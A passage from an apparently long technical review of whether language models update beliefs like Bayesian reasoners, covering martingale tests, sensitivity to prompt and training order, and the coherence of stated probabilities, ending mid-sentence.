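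Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a clinical trial of 100 patients, of whom doctors have observed 50. The company running the trial has a language model simulate the outcomes of the other 50 many times, and uses the average result to decide whether to continue the trial. If the model lacks the martingale property, its prediction for patient 100 differs from its prediction for patient 51, although nothing distinguishes the two patients. Adding simulated patients then changes the forecast on average without any new data, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

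### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Someone can predict heads with probability 2/3 because she knows the coin lands heads 2/3 of the time, or because she is unsure of the coin's bias and her average over the possible biases is 2/3. Seeing more tosses would improve her predictions only in the second case. Statisticians call the uncertainty that more data could remove epistemic, and the rest aleatoric.

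A known bias of 2/3 and the Bayesian's posterior after seven heads in ten tosses give the same probability of heads on the next toss, but different probabilities of two heads in a row. With the known bias, that probability is 4/9, or 0.4444. For the Bayesian, it is 2/3 × 9/13, or 0.4615, because a first head makes her more confident of a second. The difference, 0.0171, equals the variance of her posterior over the bias. The variance of a single toss is 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.2222, of which 0.0171 is reducible and 0.2051 is not.

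An exchangeable model gives the same estimate of reducible uncertainty whichever two future tosses one picks. When the martingale property holds, Doob's theorem implies that the prediction settles to a limit along every continuation. The spread of these limits across continuations measures the reducible uncertainty, and one can estimate it by running the model forward. Without the property, the estimate can depend on how far ahead one looks. Even small errors matter, because after 50 tosses of a fair coin the reducible variance is only about 0.005, so an error of that size in the covariance between two tosses is as large as the quantity being estimated.

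In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) avoid the long continuations. They add a few made-up cases to the prompt, let the model supply the answers, and measure how uncertain it remains, on average, about the original question. For an exact Bayesian, this remaining uncertainty is an upper bound on the irreducible part. To bring language models closer to exchangeability, they average predictions over shuffled prompts and keep only made-up cases that barely change the average prediction. This last step uses a martingale check to filter out cases that visibly violate the martingale property, but it doesn't make the underlying model exchangeable.

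### Coin tosses, Gaussian numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on fewer tasks, GPT-4. These models came out between 2020 and 2023, so the results are for systems several generations old.

In each prompt, the researchers told the model that the data were independent draws from one source, then gave it the observed data. The model generated more items, and the researchers repeated this 200 times for each setting (80 for the patients), shuffling the observed data before each run. Nothing in the prompt marked the model's own items as different from the real ones. For GPT-4, available only through a chat interface, they requested one item at a time and moved it into the user's part of the prompt.

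Falck and colleagues then computed two statistics from the generated runs. One is the difference between the average of the first half of a run and the average of the second half. The other compares items that follow a given item at different distances. In the coin task, it measures whether heads are as probable immediately after a generated head as they are several tosses later. Both should be zero on average. To allow for chance, they computed the same statistics on runs from a Bayesian with a uniform prior and took the range that covered 95% of the resulting values. The prior hardly affects this range, since replacing the uniform prior with a very lopsided one changed it by about 0.0001.

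Falck and colleagues kept most runs short because a small chance of going astray at each step adds up. A model with a 1% chance per toss of slipping into some other pattern would do so in 22% of runs of 25 tosses and in 63% of runs of 100. They thought it would be too easy to fail models for this, and they discarded outlying runs for the same reason.

With 50 observed tosses, most models passed on runs of 25, with the main exception of GPT-4, which failed when the coin's bias was 0.3 or 0.5. Failures were more frequent on runs of 100 tosses. Part of this contrast may be statistical, because longer runs contain more data. By the standard formula for sampling error, the test can detect a difference between the halves of about 0.028 with 200 runs of 25 fair tosses, and about 0.014 with 200 runs of 100. A model with a drift of 0.02 would therefore pass the short test and fail the long one. But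 sampling error can't explain the results when Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B received 100 tosses and generated 1000 more. The deviations were larger than on the shorter runs and were consistently towards more heads.

The second task used numbers from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. It is harder because a number such as −1.3 takes several tokens. When the true mean was −1 and the models saw 100 numbers and generated runs of 50 more, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the true mean was 0, models often passed on short runs.

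GPT-3.5 had a different problem in the same setting. The variance of its generated numbers was 0.711 (95% confidence interval 0.680 to 0.742), but a Bayesian who accepts the stated variance of 1 must predict with a variance above 1, because her uncertainty about the mean adds to it. This shows that the model wasn't conditionalizing on what the prompt stated about the source. The low variance doesn't violate the martingale property, though, because an exchangeable model could assume a variance of 0.7.

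The third task replaced numbers with patient records. Half the patients had a fever, and 70% of those with a fever had the disease, compared with 30% of those without. Falck and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so that each was equivalent to a coin-tossing problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the Bayesian range.

These two models did worst overall, and they were the only ones that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Falck and colleagues suggest that this training made the models less Bayesian. That fits the earlier point that later training moves the target away from the posterior predictive for text. But the models also differed in other ways, and a comparison of six models can't separate the causes.

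Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses, from coins with uniformly drawn biases, made it follow the martingale property more closely, though it still did not pass every check.

### How fast uncertainty shrinks

A Bayesian's reducible uncertainty should also fall at a predictable rate as data accumulate. Falck and colleagues measured it by how much the fraction of heads varied between runs, using runs half as long as the observed data. For a coin with bias θ and n observed tosses, the variance of that fraction is roughly

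θ(1 − θ)/n + θ(1 − θ)/(n/2) = 3θ(1 − θ)/n

The first term comes from uncertainty about the bias, and the second from chance variation in a short run. Both shrink in proportion to 1/n, so four times as many tosses should halve the standard deviation. For a fair coin, the standard deviation should fall from about 0.19 with 20 observed tosses to about 0.09 with 100.

The researchers ran this test only on the fair coin with short runs, where all the models had roughly passed the martingale checks. The spread for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian's. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian's but did not match it exactly.

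Tempering would not explain the slow shrinkage, because it multiplies the reducible variance by a constant without changing its rate of decline. An unusual prior does not explain GPT-3.5's results either. With few tosses, its runs varied too little, as if it had started with a strong prior close to the true bias. Such a prior should also keep the spread small with many tosses, but GPT-3.5's runs then varied more than the uniform-prior Bayesian's. For Llama-2-7B, a prior strong enough to explain its results with many tosses would predict a different spread with few tosses than the one observed.

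This is stronger evidence than a failed comparison with one Bayesian, because it rules out whole families of priors. But it is still informal, because Falck and colleagues did not fit such priors and test them.

### One question, answered a hundred times

People rarely ask language models to continue lists of coin tosses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same question 100 times, one letter per line, sampling each answer independently from its own probabilities. Only a few letters were possible, so they could read the exact probability of each from the model's output at every line.

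On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning problems with five options each, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. This early drift violates the martingale property, which requires the first and tenth answers to have the same distribution. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulating answers summarize the model's uncertainty. A list such as C, C, A, C indicates that C is likely and A is possible, and once the list is long enough, each new answer changes little. They present this as an intuition and have not tested it.

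They propose two remedies. One is answer seeding, which means asking the model the plain question several times in separate conversations and putting those answers at the top of the list. With five seed answers, most of the early drift disappeared.

The other remedy is fine-tuning with a self-consistency loss. The model writes several lists for the same question, and the researchers average its predicted probabilities at an earlier line and at a later line, both within the first six lines. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two averages, with the later one held fixed. If option A averages 0.5 on the first line and 0.7 on the fifth, training moves the first-line average towards 0.7. Kim and colleagues prove that if every such pair of distributions has a KL divergence of at most ε, the violation of the martingale property is at most a constant times √ε. The guarantee is loose because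 of the square root, and a divergence of 0.02 still allows the probability of an answer to shift by up to 0.1.

Fine-tuning reduced the drift substantially for Llama-3.1-8B and for OLMo-3-7B, another openly available model, on three sets of questions. The drift was smallest when Kim and colleagues combined fine-tuning with seeding. They also measured how good the resulting probabilities were. For Llama-3.1-8B on 200 CommonsenseQA questions, the results were:

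| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain question | 78.0% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

The log loss for the plain question is far above the 1.61 that uniform guessing among five options would score, so the model must have given some correct answers a probability very close to zero. Seeding and fine-tuning largely fixed this with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. For OLMo-3-7B on a set of general-knowledge questions, the calibration error was 0.151 with seeding alone and 0.299 with seeding and fine-tuning combined. Kim and colleagues accept that coherence is necessary for Bayesian prediction but doesn't guarantee calibration.

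They also describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief and the drift as a warm-up period. This is hard to accept given the second row of the table, where repeated answers without seeds gave probabilities that were right only half the time, while the plain question got 78%. The long instructions, rather than the drift, may explain some of this drop in accuracy, but the settled probabilities were worse either way. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the average final belief unchanged. That would follow if the seeds had the same distribution as the answers they replace, but the jump from 50% to 78% suggests that they do not. Since the self-consistency loss contains no information about which answers are correct, it would train a harmful drift into the model as readily as a helpful one.

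Repeated answers also differ from coin tosses in that a model's own answer is not evidence about the question, whereas a toss is evidence about the coin. The instructions forbid the model to condition on its earlier answers, so a fully obedient model would give the same probabilities on every line and pass the test. All its runs would settle at the same limit, and the estimate of reducible uncertainty would be zero even for a question on which the model was evenly split. This version of the test therefore measures self-consistency more than learning.

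Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B, where seeding again reduced the drift and raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 56% to 75%. They also had the model write full solutions to mathematics and science problems, and compared the average numerical representation of the solutions at positions five apart in the list. The averages differed more early in the list than later. This evidence is only suggestive, because different sets of solutions can have the same average. The OLMo models are much newer than those Falck and colleagues tested, but they are small compared with the leading systems of 2026, which neither study tested.

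### What does a failure refute?

Consider a model that outputs only 0 or 1. It gives the first item a probability of 0.5 of being 1. The second is 1 with probability 0.9 if the first was 1, and with probability 0.3 if the first was 0. Before anything has appeared, the probability that the second item is 1 is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The model fails the martingale test because its probability that an item is 1 is 0.5 for the first item but 0.6 for the second. But the probability of the fixed event "the second item is 1" changes exactly as conditionalization requires. It starts at 0.6 and becomes 0.9 or 0.3 once the first item appears, each with probability one half, so its expected value is still 0.6.

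The martingale test follows the prediction for "the next item", which refers to a new event at every step, whereas conditionalization constrains the probability of one event as evidence comes in. For any fixed event about the text, a language model cannot violate that constraint, because its next-token probabilities define a single joint distribution over all sequences. Aswadi and colleagues cite the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which guarantees that this distribution exists even for infinitely long sequences. This is the weak sense, described at the start, in which even a model that predicts gibberish conditionalizes on its prompt.

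The 0-and-1 model is also Bayesian in a more substantial sense. It predicts like someone who is certain that the items form a particular Markov chain, in which each item depends on the one before. Someone unsure of the two transition probabilities could have a prior over them and learn them from the data. Her probabilities would still not be exchangeable in general, but they would have a related symmetry, in which sequences that start with the same item and contain the same transitions equally often are equally probable. In the example, 1101 and 1011 both have probability 0.0135, whereas 0111, which also has three 1s and one 0, has probability 0.1215. Aswadi and colleagues use a theorem of Diaconis and Freedman, the counterpart of de Finetti's for this symmetry. If every state keeps recurring, any predictor with this symmetry is equivalent to a Bayesian learning an unknown Markov chain.

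A model that fails the martingale test isn't treating the data as exchangeable. It may still be conditionalizing, because a prior over other kinds of source may fit its predictions. Falck and colleagues' formal argument is explicitly about exchangeable data, but they go too far when they conclude that such a model is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning".

The chain also shows that averages can settle without the martingale property holding. The probability of a 1 starts at 0.5, rises to 0.6, 0.66 and 0.696, and is within 0.02 of its limit of 0.75 by the sixth item, much like the drift that Kim and colleagues found. But however long the sequence, after a 0 the next item is 1 with probability 0.3 and the one after that with probability 0.48, so the chain never acquires the martingale property. Kim and colleagues guard against this problem with a measure that holds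 the answers so far fixed and compares near with distant predictions. That measure also fell as the list grew, which is evidence against a fixed chain as the explanation of their results.

### Draws described as independent

The defence is much weaker for Falck and colleagues' experiments, because their prompts described the data as independent and identically distributed. Someone who conditionalizes on that description must give zero probability to every Markov chain in which one toss affects the next. That leaves only a prior over the coin's bias, under which the tosses are exchangeable and the martingale property therefore holds. Dependence between the tosses can explain a failure only if the model does not conditionalize on the description.

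A text predictor could have reason to doubt that the tosses are independent. Conditioning on the description having been written differs from conditioning on its being true, and people who invent lists of coin tosses often produce patterns that real coins don't. But the observed tosses in these prompts really were independent, and a sceptic should learn from them. Fifty tosses of a fair coin typically favour independence over the chain with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 by about two million to one, so someone who began by giving the two equal credence would practically rule the chain out. The same number of tosses typically favours independence by only about 1.3 to 1 over a chain with slight dependence, in which a 1 has probability 0.55 after a 1 and 0.45 after a 0. A reasoner who suspected such slight dependence could conditionalize correctly and still fail a sensitive test.

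This could excuse small deviations, but not the steady drift towards heads over 1000 generated tosses. A Bayesian would predict that drift only if they expected heads to become more common as the list got longer, even after being told that the probability is fixed and seeing 100 tosses in which it was. Even if some prior implies this, the model would be useless to the company running the trial, which needs predictions about patients given that the trial was run as described, not predictions about how a document containing that description would continue.

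A failure may or may not matter in practice. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that violations rule out an exact match with a Bayesian model of exchangeable data, and proposes measuring how much KL divergence they cause. Falck and colleagues' statistics detect violations, but the size of a statistic does not translate directly into extra log loss.

The guarantee that a language model conditionalizes on its own tokens also doesn't cover probabilities that the model states in words. Suppose someone asks the model how likely the second item is to be 1. It answers "50%" before the first item appears, "90%" if that item is a 1, and "40%" if it is a 0. If the first item is equally likely to be either, the later answers average 65% instead of 50%, so the stated probabilities are incoherent. The model's distribution over texts is still coherent, because it assigns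 probabilities to the strings "50%" and "90%", not to the events those strings describe. The definition of a language model doesn't require the numbers it writes to agree with one another or with its next-token probabilities.

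## Does the order of the evidence change what a model concludes?

The martingale test can miss order effects, as it does for the learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each toss. Shuffling the evidence and checking whether the prediction changes tests exchangeability more directly. Jayasekera and colleagues list invariance to order as one of two necessary conditions for interpreting in-context learning as Bayesian. Researchers have run the shuffling test since 2021, at first mainly to find prompts that work well.

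### Shuffled prompts

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four review snippets labelled positive or negative, then asked for the label of a new one. They tried all 24 orders. Some gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. Larger models were less sensitive to order on this task, but even models with billions of weights were sensitive to it when classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Adding more examples raised accuracy without reliably reducing the variation between orders.

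The orders that worked well differed between models, which makes it less plausible that the models were treating the order as evidence, as a reasoner who suspects a swapped coin would. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights but 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 accuracies was 0.05, so knowing which orders suited one model was almost no help in predicting which suited the other.

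Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every review the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes a related recency bias, in which models favour answers that appear near the end of the prompt. Such a bias can greatly affect accuracy. If an order shifts the log odds by 2 towards "negative", every review that the model would otherwise have called positive with a probability between 0.5 and 0.88 is labelled negative, whether or not that is correct. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't tell us how far the probabilities moved. When Lu and colleagues corrected the overall balance of labels, accuracy rose substantially, but large differences between orders remained.

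More recent models show smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. For each task they drew 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. The standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points between orders of the same examples, and 2.3 points between different sets of examples in the same order. A Bayesian's accuracy should vary between sets, because different examples are different evidence, but it should not vary between orders if she knows that the order is random.

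Larger models were less sensitive to order in some families but not in others. The spread between orders fell from 2.2 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.2 for the one with 7 billion weights, but the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights had a larger spread (2.8 points) than the one with 3 billion (1.5). GPT-5 nano's spread was 2.3 points. Part of that may be unrelated to order, since a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same prompt. If GPT-5 nano effectively guessed on a fifth of the 500 questions, with an even chance of being right each time, the guessing alone would produce a standard deviation of 1 point.

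Li and colleagues found a good order by testing up to 128 orders on separate questions. For classification, the chosen order was about 99% as accurate as the order that turned out to be best. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was only about average on another. This again suggests that the models are not responding to information in the order. Li and colleagues did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so the size of the effect in leading systems is still unknown.

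### When the rule changes partway through

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured how much weight models give to examples in different parts of a prompt. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and three schedules:

- normal labels for the first half of the examples, then flipped labels ("positive" for a bad review and vice versa);
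- flipped labels first, then normal ones;
- normal and flipped labels in alternation.

Every schedule contains equal numbers of normal and flipped labels, so a learner that gave all the examples equal weight would make the same predictions after each schedule. On almost all tasks, however, the models' predictions differed significantly between schedules and favoured whichever rule had applied most recently.

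Kossen and colleagues correctly conclude that in-context learning does not treat all the information in a prompt equally, but a Bayesian might not do so here either. Suppose she sees 20 normal labels followed by 20 flipped ones and considers two hypotheses. On the first, each label is normal with some fixed, unknown probability, and all values of that probability are equally likely beforehand. On the second, all labels follow one rule until an unknown point, then all follow the other. The sequence is about 70 billion times as probable on the second hypothesis. Even if she had thought a switch a million times less likely than a constant rate, she would now be nearly certain that a switch had occurred, and would predict flipped labels.

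So this experiment is weaker evidence against conditionalization than the shuffled prompts are, because here the order carries information. Another of their results is harder to reconcile with conditionalization. When every label in the prompt was flipped, the models learned the flipped rule to some extent, but their predictions levelled off and stayed less certain than with normal labels, even in the longest prompts the models could take. A Bayesian who initially gave the flipped rule any probability should keep becoming more confident of it, since each new example agrees with it. The models thus gave recent examples more weight than older ones, but even the longest prompts did not fully override what they had learned in training.

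### Why order invariance has to be learned

A formula such as (h + 1)/(n + 2) uses only the number of heads, h, and the number of tosses, n, so its result cannot depend on the order of the tosses. A transformer's prediction may depend on that order.

The first is causal attention, which lets each position in the text draw information only from itself and earlier positions. Suppose each attention layer averages the values at those positions, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. For the tosses HHT, the first layer outputs the running averages 1, 1 and 2/3. For THH, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 2/3. The last value is the same in both cases, but a second layer that averages all three outputs produces 0.89 for HHT and 0.39 for THH. To ignore order, the network has to learn weights that avoid or cancel this difference.

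The second reason is that engineers usually give the network each token's position explicitly, through a position encoding. Without information about order, a model could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Using position helps a model predict most text, and only a small part of the text helps it learn when to ignore position.

The preprint mentioned in the last section, which measures violations of exchangeability by the KL divergence they cause, tests how much position encodings matter. Its claims have changed since the first version of July 2025, and most of its authors work for companies. In one experiment, the researchers trained small transformers on coin tosses, using a design that pools information from all positions. Without a position encoding, the variance of the predictions across orders was about 4 × 10^−16, which is zero apart from rounding. With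 four common encodings, it was between 10^−8 and 10^−6, so the predictions changed by about a thousandth or less. Networks trained only on exchangeable data can therefore learn to ignore order almost completely. Causal attention would reveal the order even without an encoding, so the preprint is too general when it attributes the failure of exchangeability to the encoding and not to the architecture.

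In Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained language model, most of the order effect came from the position numbers. Restarting the numbering at the beginning of each example, without changing the weights or the text, reduced the variance across orders by a factor of about 21 on a prediction task where order was irrelevant. It also raised the log loss from 0.616 to 0.636, so the model moved closer to the structural standard but further from the predictive one. On a task where an example's position mattered, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

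### What an arbitrary order costs

The preprint's central calculation separates the log loss that order effects add from the rest of a model's error. Suppose p is the correct distribution for the next item, q_σ is the model's prediction when the evidence arrives in order σ, and q̄ is the average of those predictions over all orders. The expected extra loss from using one randomly chosen order is the average of D(p ‖ q_σ). Adding and subtracting log q̄ splits this into two parts:

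average of D(p ‖ q_σ) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − average of log q_σ(y)]

= D(p ‖ q̄) + Σ p(y) [log q̄(y) − average of log q_σ(y)]

The first part is the extra loss of the averaged prediction. The second part, the extra loss due to order, is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. It is zero only if the model assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes that can occur under every order.

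Suppose the correct probability of heads is 0.7, and two equally likely orders lead the model to predict 0.6 and 0.8. The average prediction is correct, so the first part of the extra loss is zero. The expected extra loss is 0.031 bits for the prediction of 0.6 and 0.041 bits for the prediction of 0.8, so the part due to order is about 0.036 bits. If both orders had led to a prediction of 0.5, the part due to order would have been zero, but the total extra loss would have been 0.119 bits.

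When a model's predictions for a coin flip differ only slightly between orders, the expected extra log loss from those differences is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), using natural logarithms. Halving the differences therefore cuts the extra loss to a quarter. Averaging over shuffled prompts, as Jayasekera and colleagues do, also reduces it quickly. With 16 random orders, the variance of the average is about a sixteenth of the variance of a single prediction, and the extra loss shrinks by the same factor.

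### How close is Qwen2.5 to a Bayesian?

The researchers compared Qwen2.5 models with a Bayesian whose prior over the coin's bias gives slightly more weight to extreme values than a uniform prior. After h heads in n tosses, she assigns heads a probability of (h + 1/2)/(n + 1) on the next toss, or 0.682 after seven heads in ten. With 256 tosses in the prompt, the expected extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. When each observation had four possible values, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

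These numbers are large compared with the loss a Bayesian could still avoid after 256 tosses. After n tosses, not knowing the exact bias adds about 1/(2n) in natural-logarithm units to her loss, which is 0.003 bits when n is 256. Adding the 7-billion-weight model's 0.020 bits gives about the loss of a Bayesian who has seen only 30 tosses. For the larger model, the equivalent is about 50 tosses. Both models clearly learn from the tosses, but by this measure they fail to use most of the evidence.

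Much of the extra loss seems to come from the order of the evidence. When predictions were averaged over many orders, they diverged from the Bayesian's by only 0.002 bits for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger. The preprint appears to measure these divergences in the opposite direction, D(q̄ ‖ p), but the direction matters little when the distributions are this close. Order would then account for about nine tenths of the extra loss. For a fair coin, an extra loss of 0.018 bits means that the predicted probability of heads typically varies by about 0.08 from one order to another. By comparison, the Bayesian's posterior for the coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.03 after the same 256 tosses.

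A second comparison asks whether the averaged predictions are closer to the Bayesian's or to those of a maximum-likelihood predictor, which simply uses the observed frequencies. To avoid infinite losses, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform prediction into every predictor. For Qwen2.5-7B the divergences, in bits, were:

| Tosses in the prompt | From the Bayesian | From the observed frequency | Prompts where the frequency rules out an outcome |
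|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 52% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 12% |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 8% |

After four tosses, the model was much closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the one that copies frequencies, mainly because it still gave tails some probability after four heads in a row. By 256 tosses the two predictors nearly coincide, so the model's close match there is not evidence that it is Bayesian rather than copying frequencies. The comparison also leaves out the probability that the model gave to anything other than heads or tails. This was about 9% after four tosses, and including it would add roughly 0.14 bits to the model's loss.

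The models also received pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line. In this task, a Bayesian's predictions are more spread out than those of a predictor that uses only the best-fitting line. With four pairs in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions diverged by 1.43 bits from the best-line predictor's and by 0.77 bits from the Bayesian's, which is still far from the Bayesian's. With 100 pairs, they still diverged from the Bayesian's by 0.13 bits.

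### Averages and single predictions

A model can have a small average loss and still draw different conclusions from the same evidence when its order changes. Log loss measures how well the model predicts over many prompts, not whether its predictions fit together as one set of beliefs about one source. Falck and colleagues objected that the predictions do not fit together in this way, and the preprint concedes this when it says that order effects refute exact equivalence with an exchangeable Bayesian.

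A user normally sees one prompt in one order. In the earlier example, the average prediction of 0.7 was exactly right, but one user was told 0.6 and another 0.8 on the same evidence. An average over prompts can also hide rare, serious errors. If a model matched the Bayesian exactly on 98% of prompts but predicted 0.5 on the other 2%, where the correct probability was 0.99, its average extra loss would be only 0.018 bits.

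How much the order of the evidence matters in practice varies a lot. On 1,200 exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B eight worked examples in 16 different orders. The probability of the right answer had a standard deviation of about 0.016 between orders, and averaging the predictions across orders lowered the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. Of the 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, 319 were wrong in every order, so order was not the main problem for those questions.

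Order mattered more when the prompt contained 3 to 60 passages of evidence. Averaging predictions over different orders improved them by 0.104 natural-log units per token for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, but only about 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. The preprint's approach is useful because it measures how much order matters, which lets us compare models, but it doesn't make the prediction from any particular order more trustworthy.

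### The order of training

In training, order can matter even when the model fits each example perfectly before moving to the next. Suppose a model predicts w1 x1 + w2 x2, with both weights starting at 0. Example A has inputs 1 and 0 and output 1. Example B has inputs 1 and 1 and output 0. The weights 1 and −1 fit both, and a Bayesian who knows that the outputs are exact will find them in either order. Gradient descent that fully fits A and then B ends at 0.5 and −0.5, which predicts 0.5 for A instead of 1. If B comes first, it ends at 1 and 0, which predicts 1 for B instead of 0.

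Gradient descent again moves both weights equally, whereas the Bayesian, having learned w1 from A, corrects only w2. Each further pass through A and then B halves the remaining distance to the correct weights. This is partly why engineers shuffle training data and go through it many times, but fine-tuning in stages does not mix old and new data.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, cite three such effects in real networks:

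- Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) found that training order can permit or block two-hop reasoning, in which a model combines two facts it learned separately. For someone who conditionalizes on both facts, the conclusion follows whichever came first.
- Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can manipulate a model by changing only the order of its training data. This attack could not work on a Bayesian who treats the data as exchangeable.
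- Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained models on data that repeated in a cycle. The models lost their ability on earlier items, but began to regain it before those items came round again.

The last effect, called anticipatory recovery, is odd from a Bayesian point of view. A Bayesian would keep what she learned from each item, so she would have nothing to recover. She might learn that the items come in a cycle and use this to predict which comes next, but her knowledge of each item would not rise and fall with its place in the cycle.

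Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model retains a trace of when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced each name with a made-up alias, and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each. Afterward, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, to distinguish people in the first group from those in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on people who were not in its training data.

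When the researchers mixed all six groups from the beginning, the probe did no better than chance (50%), so it was detecting training order rather than some difference between the groups. Retraining on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the scale. Differences in the model's confidence or activation size explained only a small part of the result.

The trace also persisted through 30 further passes over all the data in mixed order, after which the probe was still right about 63% of the time. In the two-weight example, 30 further passes would shrink the effect of order by a factor of about a billion. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent leaves the difference in place because it does not affect the loss. If so, shuffling can correct the predictions that affect the training loss while leaving other effects of order in place.

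A model can carry this trace and still conditionalize. A person can remember learning one friend's date of birth before another's without being less sure of the first. The trace would be a failure only if the timing changed the model's answers when timing was irrelevant, which the probe does not test. Information about timing could even help a model to discount old evidence only about facts that can change. Fine-tuning at a constant rate does not distinguish those facts from fixed ones.

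Some evidence suggests that models can learn to use the trace. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on one group of aliases and then another, and fine-tuned it to say which group an alias came from. It was right about 80% of the time for aliases left out of the fine-tuning. The researchers do not claim that models use this information without such training. They also tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, on fairly artificial facts that did not contradict each other.

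## Do language models revise stated probabilities by Bayes' rule?

Most of the tests so far used a language model's next-token probabilities. But someone who wants to know the probability of a diagnosis will more often ask the model for it and get a written answer, such as "70%". These stated probabilities need not be coherent, unlike the probabilities the model assigns to texts.

### Two ways to read a probability

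For a yes-or-no question, researchers can measure the probability the model gives to "yes" as its next token, or have the model write its probability as a number. The two results can be very different.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured both next-token and stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked the model whether the label applied and, in a separate prompt, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by 0.293 on average for the next-token probabilities and by 0.122 for the stated ones. The next-token probabilities usually added up to less than 1 and the stated ones to slightly more. Judged by its next-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its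 negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

This is consistent with the earlier point that a language model's token probabilities form one coherent distribution over texts. "Yes" after "Is the label X?" and "yes" after "Is the label not X?" continue two different texts, and no axiom relates their probabilities unless we interpret both as probabilities about whether the label is X. Neither the distribution over texts nor this interpretation of the answers is automatically "the model's belief". *BASIL* (2025), which studies models' tendency to go along with users, cautiously defines beliefs as the probabilities a model gives when asked, without assuming that they correspond to anything inside it.

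### Agreement with oneself and agreement with the facts

Suppose a model says that a patient has flu with probability 0.3, that flu causes a fever with probability 0.8, and that a patient without flu has a fever with probability 0.2. By Bayes' theorem, its probability of flu given a fever should be

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63

If the model outputs 0.63, its answer is consistent with its own prior and likelihoods but may still be badly wrong. For example, if the true prior is 0.05 and the true likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, the correct posterior is 0.32. Comparing the model's answer with the correct posterior is a separate test, and it requires a problem with a known prior and likelihoods.

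A simpler check of coherence doesn't need the likelihoods. By the law of iterated expectations, the model's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after seeing each possible piece of evidence, weighted by the probability it assigns to that evidence. In the example, the model should assign a probability of 0.38 to a fever, and give flu a probability of 0.63 if there is a fever and about 0.10 if there is none. The average is then 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10, or about 0.30, which matches the original probability. But a model that gave flu a probability of 0.30 whatever the thermometer showed would also pass, so this check can catch incoherent updating but can't show that the model uses the evidence.

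The internal test in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) uses four fixed hypotheses, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). Chen and colleagues ask the model for its priors and likelihoods, multiply them, and measure the KL divergence between the result and the posterior the model gives. They conclude that LLMs are not consistently Bayesian. The divergence can come from a bad update, but it can also come from inaccurate likelihoods that the model reports and doesn't use.

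### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested internal agreement with token probabilities. One of their prompts sets up a conversation about literature and continues with "My favourite author is", followed by Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is a sentence such as "I prefer reading social observers." They recorded three things:

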